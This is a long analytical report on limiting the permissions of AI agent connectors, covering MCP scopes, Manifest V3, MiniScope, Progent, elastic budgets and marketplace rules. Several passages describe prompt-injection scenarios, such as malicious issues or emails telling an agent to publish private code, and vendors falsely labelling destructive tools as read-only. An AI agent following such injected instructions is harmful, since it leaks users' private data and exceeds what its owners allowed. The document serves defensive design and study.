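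Hsu and colleagues counted 280 million users of extensions that contained malicious software over about three years. That total includes extensions that were malicious from the start, and it can count one person several times because the store counts browsers rather than people. Permission changes are more ordinary. LayerX found that 4.33% of the extensions on its customers' devices had changed their permissions in the past year, as had 25% of AI extensions. The figures don't show how many gained access and how many gave it up. As with the connectors that gained tools after users approved them, a change is not evidence of bad intent.

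### The dispute over Manifest V3 and ad blockers

Before Manifest V3, Chrome could pause each request that a page made, show it to an ad blocker and wait for the ad blocker to allow, cancel or change it. This was one of the most powerful things an extension could do. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker instead gives Chrome a list of rules, such as "block everything from this address", and Chrome applies them. The ad blocker can do much of its work without seeing the requests, so the new design is better by the standard of least privilege.

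Developers of ad blockers objected that their own code could make decisions that fixed rules could not. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) reports that privacy extensions faced new restrictions on their filters. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it had a financial interest in a change that limited ad blockers. Developers had complained of a similar conflict of interest in its Gmail rules. The conflict does not prove Google's motive in either case.

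Google replied that Manifest V3 would make extensions safer, more private and faster. It had planned the transition for early 2023 but delayed it to address developers' concerns. Manifest V3 also requires developers to include all of an extension's code in the package they submit, which makes it harder to add harmful code after a review.

Manifest V3's security benefits seem real but limited. The cookie researchers found that extensions could no longer edit requests directly as they examined them, but could still watch requests and steal the cookies they contained. About 14.5% of the extensions that used the new rules also requested permission to watch traffic, which gave up much of the privacy benefit. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* found that 290 (56%) of the malicious extensions it examined could still work under Manifest V3. The change might have stopped the others, at least until attackers rewrote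 them.

Attackers have continued to publish harmful extensions since then. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions launched between January and mid-September 2025 and found 154 previously unreported malicious ones. QuickLens must have used Manifest V3 too, because the store stopped accepting new Manifest V2 extensions in 2022.

Firefox adopted Manifest V3 but kept the function that ad blockers wanted. This shows that a browser could accept most of Google's changes without limiting ad blockers, though Firefox's users remain exposed to malicious extensions that edit their traffic. Google could have kept the function for ad blockers that passed a stricter review, much as it let Tasker keep access to text messages on Android. But Google would still have had a conflict of interest, because it would have decided which ad blockers qualified.

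## Can protocol design make narrow grants the default?

Chrome disables a whole extension when an update needs more access than the user has approved. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the connector's server refuses only the request that lacks permission, and the host can ask the user for the missing scope and try again. A vendor can therefore start with narrow access at less risk of losing existing users.

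Model Context Protocol (2025) lists this incremental consent among the major changes in its November 2025 revision. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the next revision on 28 July 2026. Its authorization changes mostly help a host verify that it is dealing with the right authorization server. Descope, which sells login software, also lists a new rule on how hosts combine new scopes with old ones. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July changes as refinements of ideas that OAuth developers have known for years.

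### How a connector gets more access

Suppose a connector for stored files has one scope for reading and another for writing.

1. The host contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it needs, `files:read`.
2. The user approves that scope, and the host receives a token that can read files but not change them.
3. Later, the user asks the agent to save a document. The server refuses with status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and names `files:write`.
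4. The host asks the user to approve both scopes, receives a new token and repeats the request.

The user now sees the request for write access after giving the agent a task that needs it. In an example from WorkOS, the refusal includes a reason: "File write permission required for this operation". Auth0 says the change supports least privilege because agents no longer need to request every permission in advance.

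The flow helps only where connectors use OAuth, and most of the live servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan did not use it. How much the flow helps also depends on how finely the vendor divides its scopes. GitHub's connector can follow every step and still end up with the `repo` scope.

### The defaults favour broad access

The Model Context Protocol's rules recommend, but don't require, that a server specify scopes when it first refuses a request. If it doesn't, the host requests every scope on the server's published list. If the vendor hasn't published a list, the host leaves scopes out of its request, and the authorization server decides what to grant.

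A vendor that does no work on scopes can therefore receive all of them, while one that wants narrow access has to figure out which scopes each tool needs. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a connector that named no scopes would get none.

Naming scopes doesn't guarantee a narrow grant either. The server may name more scopes than its published list contains, and the host must treat those scopes as required for the current operation. A vendor can therefore name ten scopes where one would do without breaking the rules.

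At each later step-up, the host should request the new scopes plus all those it has already requested. Permissions therefore accumulate, as they do with other OAuth apps. Read literally, the rule also covers scopes that the user has refused, so the host would ask for them again at the next step-up.

Nothing in MCP's flow narrows a grant after step-up authorization widens it. OAuth lets an application request a narrower token when it renews one, but MCP has no rule directing hosts to do so. Step-up authorization therefore delays excess access but does not remove it.

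### The request loop that led to the union rule

The union rule fixes a real problem. WunderGraph, which makes software for exposing APIs to agents, built a server with a separate scope for each kind of operation and tested it with the official example client from MCP's TypeScript toolkit. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes the results.

The client connected with `employees:read` and fetched a list of employees. It then tried to update an employee's mood, which required `employees:write`. The server's response specified that scope, but the client requested it in place of the old scope instead of adding it. The new token could write but not read. The next request required read access, so the client swapped the scopes back, and the browser kept opening for approval in an endless loop.

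MCP's rules at the time partly caused this. They required the server to repeat the scopes the client already had, although under the OAuth standard that MCP builds on, a refusal should name only the scopes needed for the requested resource. MCP's own security advice also called for servers to be precise. WunderGraph added a setting that repeats the old scopes for clients that don't keep track of them, and Soormally proposed that clients combine the scopes themselves. The July 2026 revision adopted that approach.

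Until then, vendors had one more reason to request everything at the start, because doing so avoided the problem that could break connectors that followed the security advice.

A host could also have avoided the loop by keeping both tokens and attaching the narrower one to each request. The host would have had the same total access, but someone who stole the reading token could not have used it to write.

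### Tool annotations

Annotations, a separate part of the protocol added in March 2025, include four labels that describe a tool's behaviour. They don't change a grant, but they can affect when the host asks the user for approval. The Model Context Protocol blog explains the labels and the values a host should assume if the vendor leaves them out.

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
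|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool only read? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with anything outside its own system? | Yes |

These defaults are cautious, unlike the one for scopes. If a vendor doesn't label its tools, the host should treat them as dangerous and ask for approval more often, which gives the vendor a reason to add labels. In practice, many servers have no labels, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

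Vendors also have a reason to label tools falsely, because a host may skip the approval prompt for a tool marked as read-only. A server can apply that label to a tool that deletes files. MCP therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a label it can't trust. The answer was to let each host decide, based on the information it has about the server. Most hosts treat a connector as trusted once the user chooses to install it.

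By early 2026, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or similar features. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. Another would add labels for governance and for what users see, and the other three would mark unsafe output, secrets and trusted tools. Some of these could help a host detect the lethal trifecta when a user combines several connectors in one session.

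The blog distinguishes a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, from a contract, which has to be true. Least privilege needs contracts because hints can't guarantee that a limit holds. An annotation could prompt the host to ask before a deletion, but only a token without permission to delete, or a check outside the vendor's control, can guarantee that nothing is deleted.

### Requests that name the object

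Scopes rarely limit which objects an action may affect. *Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an OAuth standard from 2023, lets an application send what *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) calls "structured authorization details", which can specify the type of access, the actions and the particular item. For example, an application could request permission to list the issues of repository X, and the token would permit only that.

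The standard is a format, so it has no test results of its own. Its main burden falls on the service, which has to define each type of request, explain it on the consent screen and enforce it. A precise request can also interrupt a task. If an agent has permission for repository X and finds that the fault is in repository Y, the service will refuse access to Y until the user approves another request. MCP's refusals name scopes, so a server has no standard way to tell a host which details to send.

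*Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the same criticism of scopes. A scope can permit bank transfers, for example, without specifying the amount or the recipient. The paper's alternative, PAuth, derives permission from the user's task and records it in signed messages. In the paper's benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call, but real users will give less clear instructions than those in a benchmark.

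### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work with the scopes that services already offer. Their system sits between the agent and the services. When the agent submits its plan, MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each planned call and finds the cheapest combination that covers them all. It minimises

Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

where *x*ₛ is 1 if the combination includes scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of API methods it permits. Existing grants stay in the combination, so the system asks only for additions.

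The user can allow each added permission once, for the session or always. MiniScope discards session permissions when the session ends, which MCP's step-up flow doesn't do. MiniScope also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks every call. Those credentials may still be broad, so anyone who stole them from MiniScope's storage could do more than the agent could.

The calculation isn't trivial, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods work with scopes from more than one branch of its hierarchy. In MiniScope's tests, commercial language models asked to choose the scopes found the best set 70–83% of the time, and open models did so 20–34% of the time. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. MiniScope's own method added only 1–6% to the time a task took.

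However, counting methods is a crude way to measure a scope's power. A scope with one method for deleting files would rank as narrower than a scope with 20 methods for reading them. The count also doesn't reflect how many objects a scope reaches. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading only public events permits more methods than the general scope for reading events, so MiniScope ranks the public-only scope as broader. Xu adds that the researchers don't discuss whether their best answer is unique, and he found many tasks with more than one minimal grant.

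Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to check connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. The table shows how many methods each connector's requested scopes permitted, and how many the smallest set of scopes that supported all its tools would have permitted.

| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, smallest | Claude, requested | Claude, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
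| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, advertised only the ability to read email but requested permission to change and delete it. Claude's extra scope for Google files was optional.

This is some of the most direct evidence that coarse APIs don't fully explain the broad grants. MiniScope chooses only from existing scopes, so in all six cases a narrower set was available that would have supported every tool. OpenAI may have expected to add tools that write data and wanted to avoid a second consent prompt, but the comparison can't show its reasons. Nine connectors are also a small sample, and many connectors have changed since the study.

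Zhu and colleagues don't report how often MiniScope wrongly refuses an action. It requests every scope in the agent's plan, so the burden on users comes mainly from prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The researchers avoided permissions for single objects because they feared that users would approve them without reading.

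### Rules written from the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate permissions at that finer level of detail. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that specifies which tools the agent may call and with which inputs. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow.

The agent may discover during the task that it needs something else, so the model can propose changes to the policy. A program called a solver compares the calls allowed by the new policy, *A*′, with those allowed by the old one, *A*. If *A*′ ⊆ *A*, the change only removes access, and Progent applies it automatically. If the new policy would allow any extra call, Progent asks for approval. A malicious email might fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't expand the agent's access without triggering a request for approval.

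The researchers tested Progent on the AgentDojo benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in simulated emails, bank records, messages and travel bookings. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Better models have less to gain, but Progent still reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

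The researchers set Progent to accept every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the approval step doesn't explain the 1.0%. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which reduced successful attacks to 2.5% even without updates. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Another defence in the comparison chose whole tools at the start and removed the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and made the agent fail more legitimate tasks. An agent that needs to email Alice needs the email tool, and if the policy can't restrict the recipient, the agent can also email the attacker. Shortening the tool list therefore can't fully replace restricting the inputs to each tool.

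Shi and colleagues measured how Progent affected task completion, not how often it wrongly refused actions. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy changes expanded the agent's access, which suggests few interruptions. But the AgentDojo setup always allowed read-only tools that looked harmless, so the agent rarely needed to ask for more read access. An owner who also restricts reading would probably see more requests.

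### Access that expires

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed in October 2026, would make agents return access they no longer need. An agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more within limits the owner sets. Each minute of borrowed access uses up part of a budget that refills over time. In the researchers' example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3, and the agent can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20.

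The price also depends on the combination of risks in a session. Parkinson and colleagues' system tracks whether the agent has had any of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. One of these multiplies the price by 1.5, and two multiply it by 3. The system refuses any request that would give the agent all three, regardless of budget. Giving access back doesn't reset the record, because the model may retain what it has read.

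In one worked example, an agent must repair a failed build in a public repository. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then gets write access for another six minutes at 14 units a minute, for a total of 93 units. Borrowing both kinds of access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units. The agent sees these rates while planning, so it has a reason to delay the request for write access and to return it early.

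In another example, a malicious issue contains instructions for the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories, and each request uses more of its budget than the last. The system refuses the request to publish. When the agent doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth repository, the owner sees a single request covering 22 repositories.

These examples come from a simulation that the researchers present as an illustration. Nobody has tested whether real models respond to the prices or how often the system would block legitimate work. Some wrong refusals are predictable. For example, an agent that had read untrusted issues and private code could not copy a harmless piece of that code to a public repository unless the owner made an exception. A malicious instruction could also use up the budget and stop the agent from finishing its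 real task.

Unlike simpler systems, the proposal does address how to limit what an agent can accumulate across many actions. Surapani and colleagues identify this as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Progent can judge each call against the task, but a series of individually reasonable calls may still collect more than the user intended.

### The issue summary under each design

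For the user who wants a summary of one repository's open issues, Progent's initial policy could allow `list_issues` only for that repository and only for open issues. The other 40 default tools would remain connected, but the agent could not call them.

If a malicious issue contained an instruction to publish a private file, the agent's call to `get_file_contents` would match no rule, so Progent would block it. If the instruction also led the model that writes the policy to allow the call, the solver would detect the expanded permissions and prompt the user.

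Adding `issue_read` to read the comments under the issues would also be an expansion, although a harmless one. If Progent rejected all expansions, the user would get a summary without those comments. If it prompted the user for approval, the user would have to distinguish this request from the attacker's.

| Design | What the agent could do | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's step-up flow | Use any enabled tool that `repo` covers, in any of the user's repositories | GitHub's scopes |
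| MiniScope | The same, because the connector requires `repo` to list issues | GitHub's scopes |
| Rich Authorization Requests | List issues in one repository | GitHub defining and enforcing that request |
| Progent | List open issues in one repository | A check on every call |
| Elastic least privilege | Read issues in the repositories in its baseline | Control over every credential the agent can use |

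A GitHub App's narrow tokens, which expire after an hour, already provide part of what the elastic design needs. A host that used them could narrow the token itself, whereas Progent leaves the token unchanged.

### When users write the rules

Most of these designs leave the hard cases to the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well that works with 113 people who did not work in software. In August 2026, each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 that the assigned tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

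One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model screened actions | Wrote their own rules |
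|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

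The participants' rules explain much of this. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The clearest missed opportunity was private information. No task required it, so choosing "never" would not have blocked any of the tasks, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

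It is less clear why this group approved so many prompts. People who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the prompts went mainly to more permissive users. That could raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. Yan's study design can't separate the effect of writing rules from other differences between the groups.

The results also depend on how overreach is defined. Participants often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, including 88% of those who judged every action separately. The call was outside the task, but many people may have wanted it. Nobody's money or data was at stake. Yan also recruited extra people later, but only for the group that wrote rules. The gap was slightly larger among the participants from the original random assignment, though only 16 of them had written rules.

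The result raises a concern about step-up authorization, which also asks users to make decisions during the task. Starting with narrow access protects users only if they refuse some of the later requests for more access. Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

### What a protocol can enforce when vendors choose the scopes

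A protocol can set the default that applies when a vendor does nothing. MCP could change its fallback so a server that names no scopes gets none, which would force vendors to name what they need. It could also have hosts drop scopes the agent hasn't used for some time and request them again later. Each change would cause extra prompts or broken connectors at first, so the protocol's maintainers would need hosts and vendors to accept that disruption.

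MCP could also require vendors to publish which scopes each tool needs. Zhu and colleagues had to assemble that information from services' documentation. With a standard list, any host could calculate the smallest sufficient grant before showing the consent screen. It could also detect a connector that requests more access than its tools need.

No such rule would make GitHub split its `repo` scope. A vendor could also truthfully declare that every one of its tools needs the same broad scope. The protocol can check whether a request matches a declaration, but not whether the vendor could have designed narrower scopes.

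Hosts and employers can set tighter limits without the vendor's help. Since July 2026, MCP has required each request over the web to include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the request. This works well for `delete_file` but poorly for Cloudflare's `execute`, where one name covers every operation. Progent's rules on inputs are more precise, but they would also work poorly for a tool whose input is a program.

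These limits apply only to calls that pass through the host or the gateway. They would help against a confused agent or a malicious instruction, but not against a stolen token, as in the Drift case. Limiting what a thief can do with a token requires narrow permissions on the token itself, which the service has to offer and the vendor has to request.

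## Which marketplace rules could make narrow tools the default?

The company that runs a directory can inspect a connector and refuse to list it if the vendor could have built a narrower one, a check that can't be written into a protocol. Vendors have good reason to comply, because a listing helps new users find them. But the directory has limited leverage, because users can also add a server by its address as a "custom" connector, which Anthropic does not review.

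### What the hosts require now

To enter Claude's directory, a vendor must put reading and writing in separate tools. Anthropic rejects any tool that can do both, even if its description explains which operations are safe, and prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. Its advice to vendors sets no maximum number of tools. Vendors must also label every tool as read-only or destructive, and the same advice attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels. A vendor can fix this by adding the labels, which makes the connector clearer but doesn't narrow its access.

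The labels determine when Claude asks for approval. Read-only tools can run without confirmation. According to the vendor checklist, destructive tools always prompt for approval, but Anthropic tells administrators they can set write and delete tools to "Always allow".

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a separate tool for each operation. That should rule out designs like Cloudflare's, in which one `execute` tool covers a whole API. Vendors must also collect only the data the connector needs and request only the permissions "necessary for the plugin to function".

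OpenAI and Anthropic define "destructive" differently. OpenAI applies the label to an email that the sender can't take back. Anthropic applies it to tools that "modify or delete data", so it's unclear whether sending an email counts. A vendor that lists the same server in both directories has to satisfy both definitions with one label.

Microsoft 365 Copilot asks the user for permission the first time it uses a plugin. After that, according to Microsoft, it retrieves data without asking but prompts before other operations, unless developers change this for individual operations. Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* explains the separate controls in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* compares what administrators can control in several other products. The table combines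 these accounts with the hosts' own.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Copilot Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company starts with | No connector until an owner adds it | Connectors on for Business plans, mostly off for Enterprise and Edu | Every tool on when the company adds a server |
| Control over a single tool | Always allow, needs approval or blocked | On or off, if the connector supports it | On or off |
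| Control over tools added later | None in PromptArmor's comparison | Enable all, enable only those that read, or disable | Off, if the company has switched off "Allow all" |

### What the rules leave open

None of these rules ties a connector's access to the user's task. OpenAI's rule comes closest, but it limits permissions to what the connector needs, so a vendor whose connector has 40 tools can request permission for all 40 even if the user wants only one. Zhu and colleagues found that OpenAI's own Gmail connector did not meet this standard.

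Anthropic's published criteria don't limit scopes. Its directory policy restricts what a connector may take from the user's conversation, but not what it may request from the service it connects to. Vendors must also accept seven statements when they submit a connector, on subjects such as financial transactions and prompt injection, but none is about requesting the fewest permissions. Anthropic leaves users to review the scopes when they sign in.

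Tools added after approval are a larger gap, and two of the three hosts widened it in 2026. OpenAI used to lock a connector's tools "for safety" once the connector was published, according to a guideline quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. As late as August, any new tool required a new version and another review, according to *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. OpenAI now scans each server daily and makes a new tool available once it passes automated checks, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*.

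Microsoft made a similar change over the summer. Its agents used to keep the list of tools they were published with, but now fetch the current list from the server as they run. Administrators can see that an agent works this way, but they see a placeholder instead of its list of tools. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, they can't switch this off without disabling or restricting the whole agent. Microsoft checks each new or changed tool for prompt injection and breaches of its responsible-AI rules before activating it.

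Anthropic never required a review of new tools, and it lets vendors add them by deploying the change to their server. In July, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also stated that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that, and the directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews" without giving their timing.

The old locks had drawbacks. When a vendor's change to a tool broke the approved version, users could see errors until somebody reviewed the update. *MCP App updates / notification*, by Shay-NoodleSeed, reports that ChatGPT did not tell administrators when an update was waiting. Review also did not stop connectors from growing. Dropbox's connector tripled its number of tools in May and June 2026, when OpenAI's lock was apparently in force. An automated check can catch a false label or a malicious description, but it would presumably pass an honest tool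 that most users don't need.

Some hosts also switch on write tools by default. OpenAI recently moved the actions for Google's documents, spreadsheets and presentations into its Google Drive connector. These actions are on by default for Business customers and off by default for Enterprise and Edu customers, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Microsoft's security guidance warns that activating every server in its catalogue by default violates least privilege, because of the damage one compromised agent could do. Yet Microsoft's Copilot Studio turns on every tool of each server a company adds.

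### Fresh consent when access widens

A host could ask for each user's approval before an agent uses a new tool that widens its access, such as a connector's first write tool. Users would see more prompts, and vendors would lose users who refuse or ignore them. This could defeat the rule's purpose, as Chrome's re-approval prompts show, because a vendor can avoid later prompts by requesting everything at the start.

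Suppose 1,000 people consider a connector, and 900 would accept it with read access only, but 850 would if it also requested write access. If the vendor starts with read access and adds write tools next year, the host will disable the connector until each user approves it again, and 20% of users never will.

A vendor that starts with read access and later adds write tools ends up with 720 users, while one that requests write access at the start keeps 850. Requesting write access at the start therefore retains more users on average if the chance of adding write tools is above about 28%. A vendor with only a vague plan to add them would request write access now, and users would bear the risk even if it never added them.

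The host can remove most of this incentive by letting people who refuse write access keep the tools they already have. The cautious vendor then keeps all 900 users, 720 of them with write access, so it always has more users than the vendor that asked for everything. A vendor may still prefer the broad request if write access brings in enough revenue. If write access is worth as much to the vendor as read access, the broad request is the better choice when the chance of adding write tools is above 38%. That threshold drops to 16% if the host disables the connector for people who refuse.

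OpenAI already has most of the system it would need to hold back a new write tool until each user turns it on. According to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, when OpenAI holds back a changed tool, the previous definition stays live and other tools can pass review separately. OpenAI currently gives workspace administrators a choice about new tools, but the entry on personal accounts in its *Plugin UI changelog* covers only when ChatGPT asks for permission.

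The host should also refuse any scope that no current tool uses, as Chrome tries to do for extensions by banning "future proofing". OpenAI falls short of this with its Microsoft connectors. When administrators review the permissions, they see some actions marked "Upcoming", which OpenAI includes for approval before they are available. Administrators can decline optional permissions, and an upcoming action may share a permission with an existing one, but nobody has to ask later for a permission that was approved in advance.

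Vendors could evade a fresh-consent rule by adding operations to an existing tool, as GitHub did with its tool for pull request reviews. To catch this, a host would need to compare each tool's inputs as well as its name. OpenAI's scans do compare inputs, but they can't detect a change that doesn't alter the tool's definition. For example, the vendor's server could start deleting files in response to a call that used to archive them.

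### Write tools off until the user enables them

Anthropic advises companies to start with read-only access and add write access once a team's work shows a need for it. It reasons that searching and fetching are useful immediately, and that adding access later disrupts nobody, whereas removing it breaks routines people have built. A directory could apply this advice to everyone by listing each connector with its write tools turned off by default.

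The rule would inconvenience people whose first task involves writing data, and vendors whose products do little besides that, such as tools for filing tickets. Many vendors would be unaffected, since more than half of ChatGPT's connectors had no write tools in June 2026. GitHub's experience strongly supports the rule, because most users leave its read-only mode off, but its change to the default tools reached everyone who left the settings alone.

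OpenAI turns Google Drive write actions off by default for Enterprise customers and on for Business customers, so comparing the two groups could show how much the default matters. If nearly all Enterprise administrators have switched write actions on, the stricter default mainly wastes their time. If many have left them off and their staff use Drive as much as before, Business customers probably have write access they don't need. The comparison would be rough because Enterprise customers are generally more cautious. OpenAI has the data but has not published it.

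A vendor could get around the rule by labelling a write tool as read-only. OpenAI's automated review looks for such mismatches, and it is much easier to prove that a label is false than that a tool is unnecessary. An accurate read-only label can also mislead, because a search tool can leak data even when write tools are switched off. PromptArmor points out that a search tool sends its query to another company's server, so an attacker who runs that server could collect whatever the agent put in the query.

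The token is harder to narrow, because switching off a tool doesn't change the token's scopes. The host would have to request only the scopes that the enabled tools need. OpenAI's permission review for Microsoft connectors works this way for companies. An administrator who wants to drop a permission first disables every action that requires it. Microsoft's consent screen then offers only "Accept" or "Cancel" for the complete request, so any narrowing has to happen first.

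### One purpose per connector

Chrome's single-purpose policy makes developers split unrelated features into separate extensions. A connector directory could similarly ask GitHub to publish one connector for issues and another for code. A user who only wanted issue summaries would then not receive the tools for merging and deleting.

Each extra listing means more work for the vendor. For every connector that acts on a user's account, OpenAI asks for a test account, five cases in which the connector should act, three in which it shouldn't, and a video. Users would have to install and authorise several connectors instead of one. Vendors could also evade the rule by describing the purpose broadly, since "managing your projects" covers almost anything in GitHub.

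Splitting the connector would not narrow coarse scopes. If GitHub's connector were split in two, both new connectors would still need `repo`, so the user would have two broad tokens to protect instead of one. The rule makes most sense for services whose scopes are already divided the way the connectors would be, such as mail and calendars.

The existing rules on individual tools are a more modest version of the same idea and are easier to check, but they don't exclude every broad tool. GitHub's merged tool for pull request reviews can both create and delete reviews, yet it would satisfy Anthropic's ban on mixing reading and writing in one tool because it only writes. Jentic appeared in Claude's directory with a single tool that could execute any call, whether reading or writing. Anthropic may have listed it before adopting the ban or made an exception.

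### Paid assessment for broad scopes

Google's restricted scopes show that a fee can lead developers to accept less access when a narrower scope exists, but it costs small developers a lot.

The same fee would probably do more harm in a connector directory. Few connectors earn money directly, so a vendor facing a $15,000 bill could leave the directory and tell its customers to paste in the server's address, which would allow the same access with no review. The fee would also break Anthropic's promise that listing is free and "never will be" pay-to-play.

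A fee that rises with the number of users would be fairer, and a host could waive it for any vendor that accepts a narrower scope. The assessor should also have to decide whether the connector needs the access it requests, which Google's assessors did not do.

### Comparison and ranking

Google's warnings to Android developers about unusual permissions put almost no burden on them and may have persuaded some to request less. A host could send similar warnings to connector vendors. These would miss any unnecessary access that all mail connectors request, and a vendor could avoid a warning by describing its connector so that it is compared with ones that request more access.

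Hosts have better information than Google had, because every call from the agent passes through them. Anthropic says its dashboard already gives each vendor the error rates and call counts for its 15 most-used tools. Data on the least-used tools would be more useful for setting narrow defaults. If only 1% of a connector's users ever call its tool for deleting projects, the other 99% could start without it. A vendor could inflate a tool's call count by instructing the model to call it unnecessarily, though Anthropic and OpenAI both ban several kinds of manipulative description.

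Marketplaces could turn this information into an incentive by using it to rank connectors. Anthropic ranks connectors by the number of accounts that sent the server any message in the last 30 days, including accounts that never finished signing in. OpenAI promotes a few connectors for usefulness and user satisfaction. Neither method accounts for how much access a connector has, and a vendor can only gain under both by adding tools for a new kind of customer.

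A host might instead lower a connector's rank for write tools that are on by default and that most of its users never call. Counting tools alone would be a mistake because it would favor Jentic's three tools over a connector that a vendor had carefully split into many. Rarely used tools can be important, such as one that restores a deleted database, so the penalty should apply to having such a tool on by default, and a vendor could avoid it by making the tool optional. No directory has published a test of this, and the nearest precedent, the hint about visibility in Google's warnings to Android developers, is inconclusive.

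### The case against strict rules

Agents are useful because they can do things their users didn't plan for. An agent repairing a failed build at night can't finish if its owner is asleep and the write tool it needs is off. Anthropic tells companies that connecting a first tool early is one of the most effective ways to get staff using Claude, and every additional step puts some people off. This is a good argument for making tools easy to enable, but a weaker one for enabling them in advance, because most people who never need a tool gain nothing from having it ready.

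The burden on small vendors depends heavily on the rule. Adspirer, which makes a connector for managing advertisements, had to answer three questions about each of its 36 tools when it applied to ChatGPT's directory. The 108 answers took about an hour, or roughly 33 seconds each. OpenAI has since dropped the requirement. Such paperwork is less of a burden than a security assessment and gives vendors a small reason to submit fewer tools, but the short time spent on each answer suggests that vendors don't think very hard about what they write.

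The most serious objection is that hosts would be regulating their competitors. Under OpenAI's guidelines, connectors should do things that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex can't do natively. OpenAI could therefore put a vendor in breach by copying its feature. OpenAI also reserves the right to remove any connector at any time, for any reason and without notice, and it hears appeals itself.

Microsoft sells mail, chat and document software that competes with the services behind many connectors. It gave automatic tool updates to its own agents first, with other publishers to follow. Testing a risky feature on its own products may be reasonable, but until other publishers get the feature, they have to republish an agent for every change. In April 2026, Anthropic described its directory as a level playing field with one review process for everyone. The directory now has two levels of review,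 and only connectors at the higher level can show embedded websites inside Claude. Anthropic's software chooses candidates for that level by how useful they are to Claude's users.

This doesn't prove that hosts would abuse access rules, but some rules would be easier to abuse than others. A rule that write tools are off by default leaves little room for favouritism, because anyone can check whether a tool can write and whether it started on. A rule that connectors request only the access they need requires someone to decide what a rival's product needs. Google made that kind of judgement when it gave Tasker an exception on Android and refused one to Cerberus. If hosts adopt discretionary rules, they should at least apply them to their own connectors and publish the reasons for each refusal.

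### What buyers and the law can do

Companies can limit tools themselves without waiting for the directories. They can leave "Allow all" off in Copilot Studio, choose "Disable new actions" in ChatGPT and block write tools in Claude. For connectors that support managed sign-in, Anthropic also lets administrators choose which permissions Claude may request, which limits the access token as well as the tool list. According to Anthropic, administrators can then give a team less access than the company-wide policy allows, but not more.

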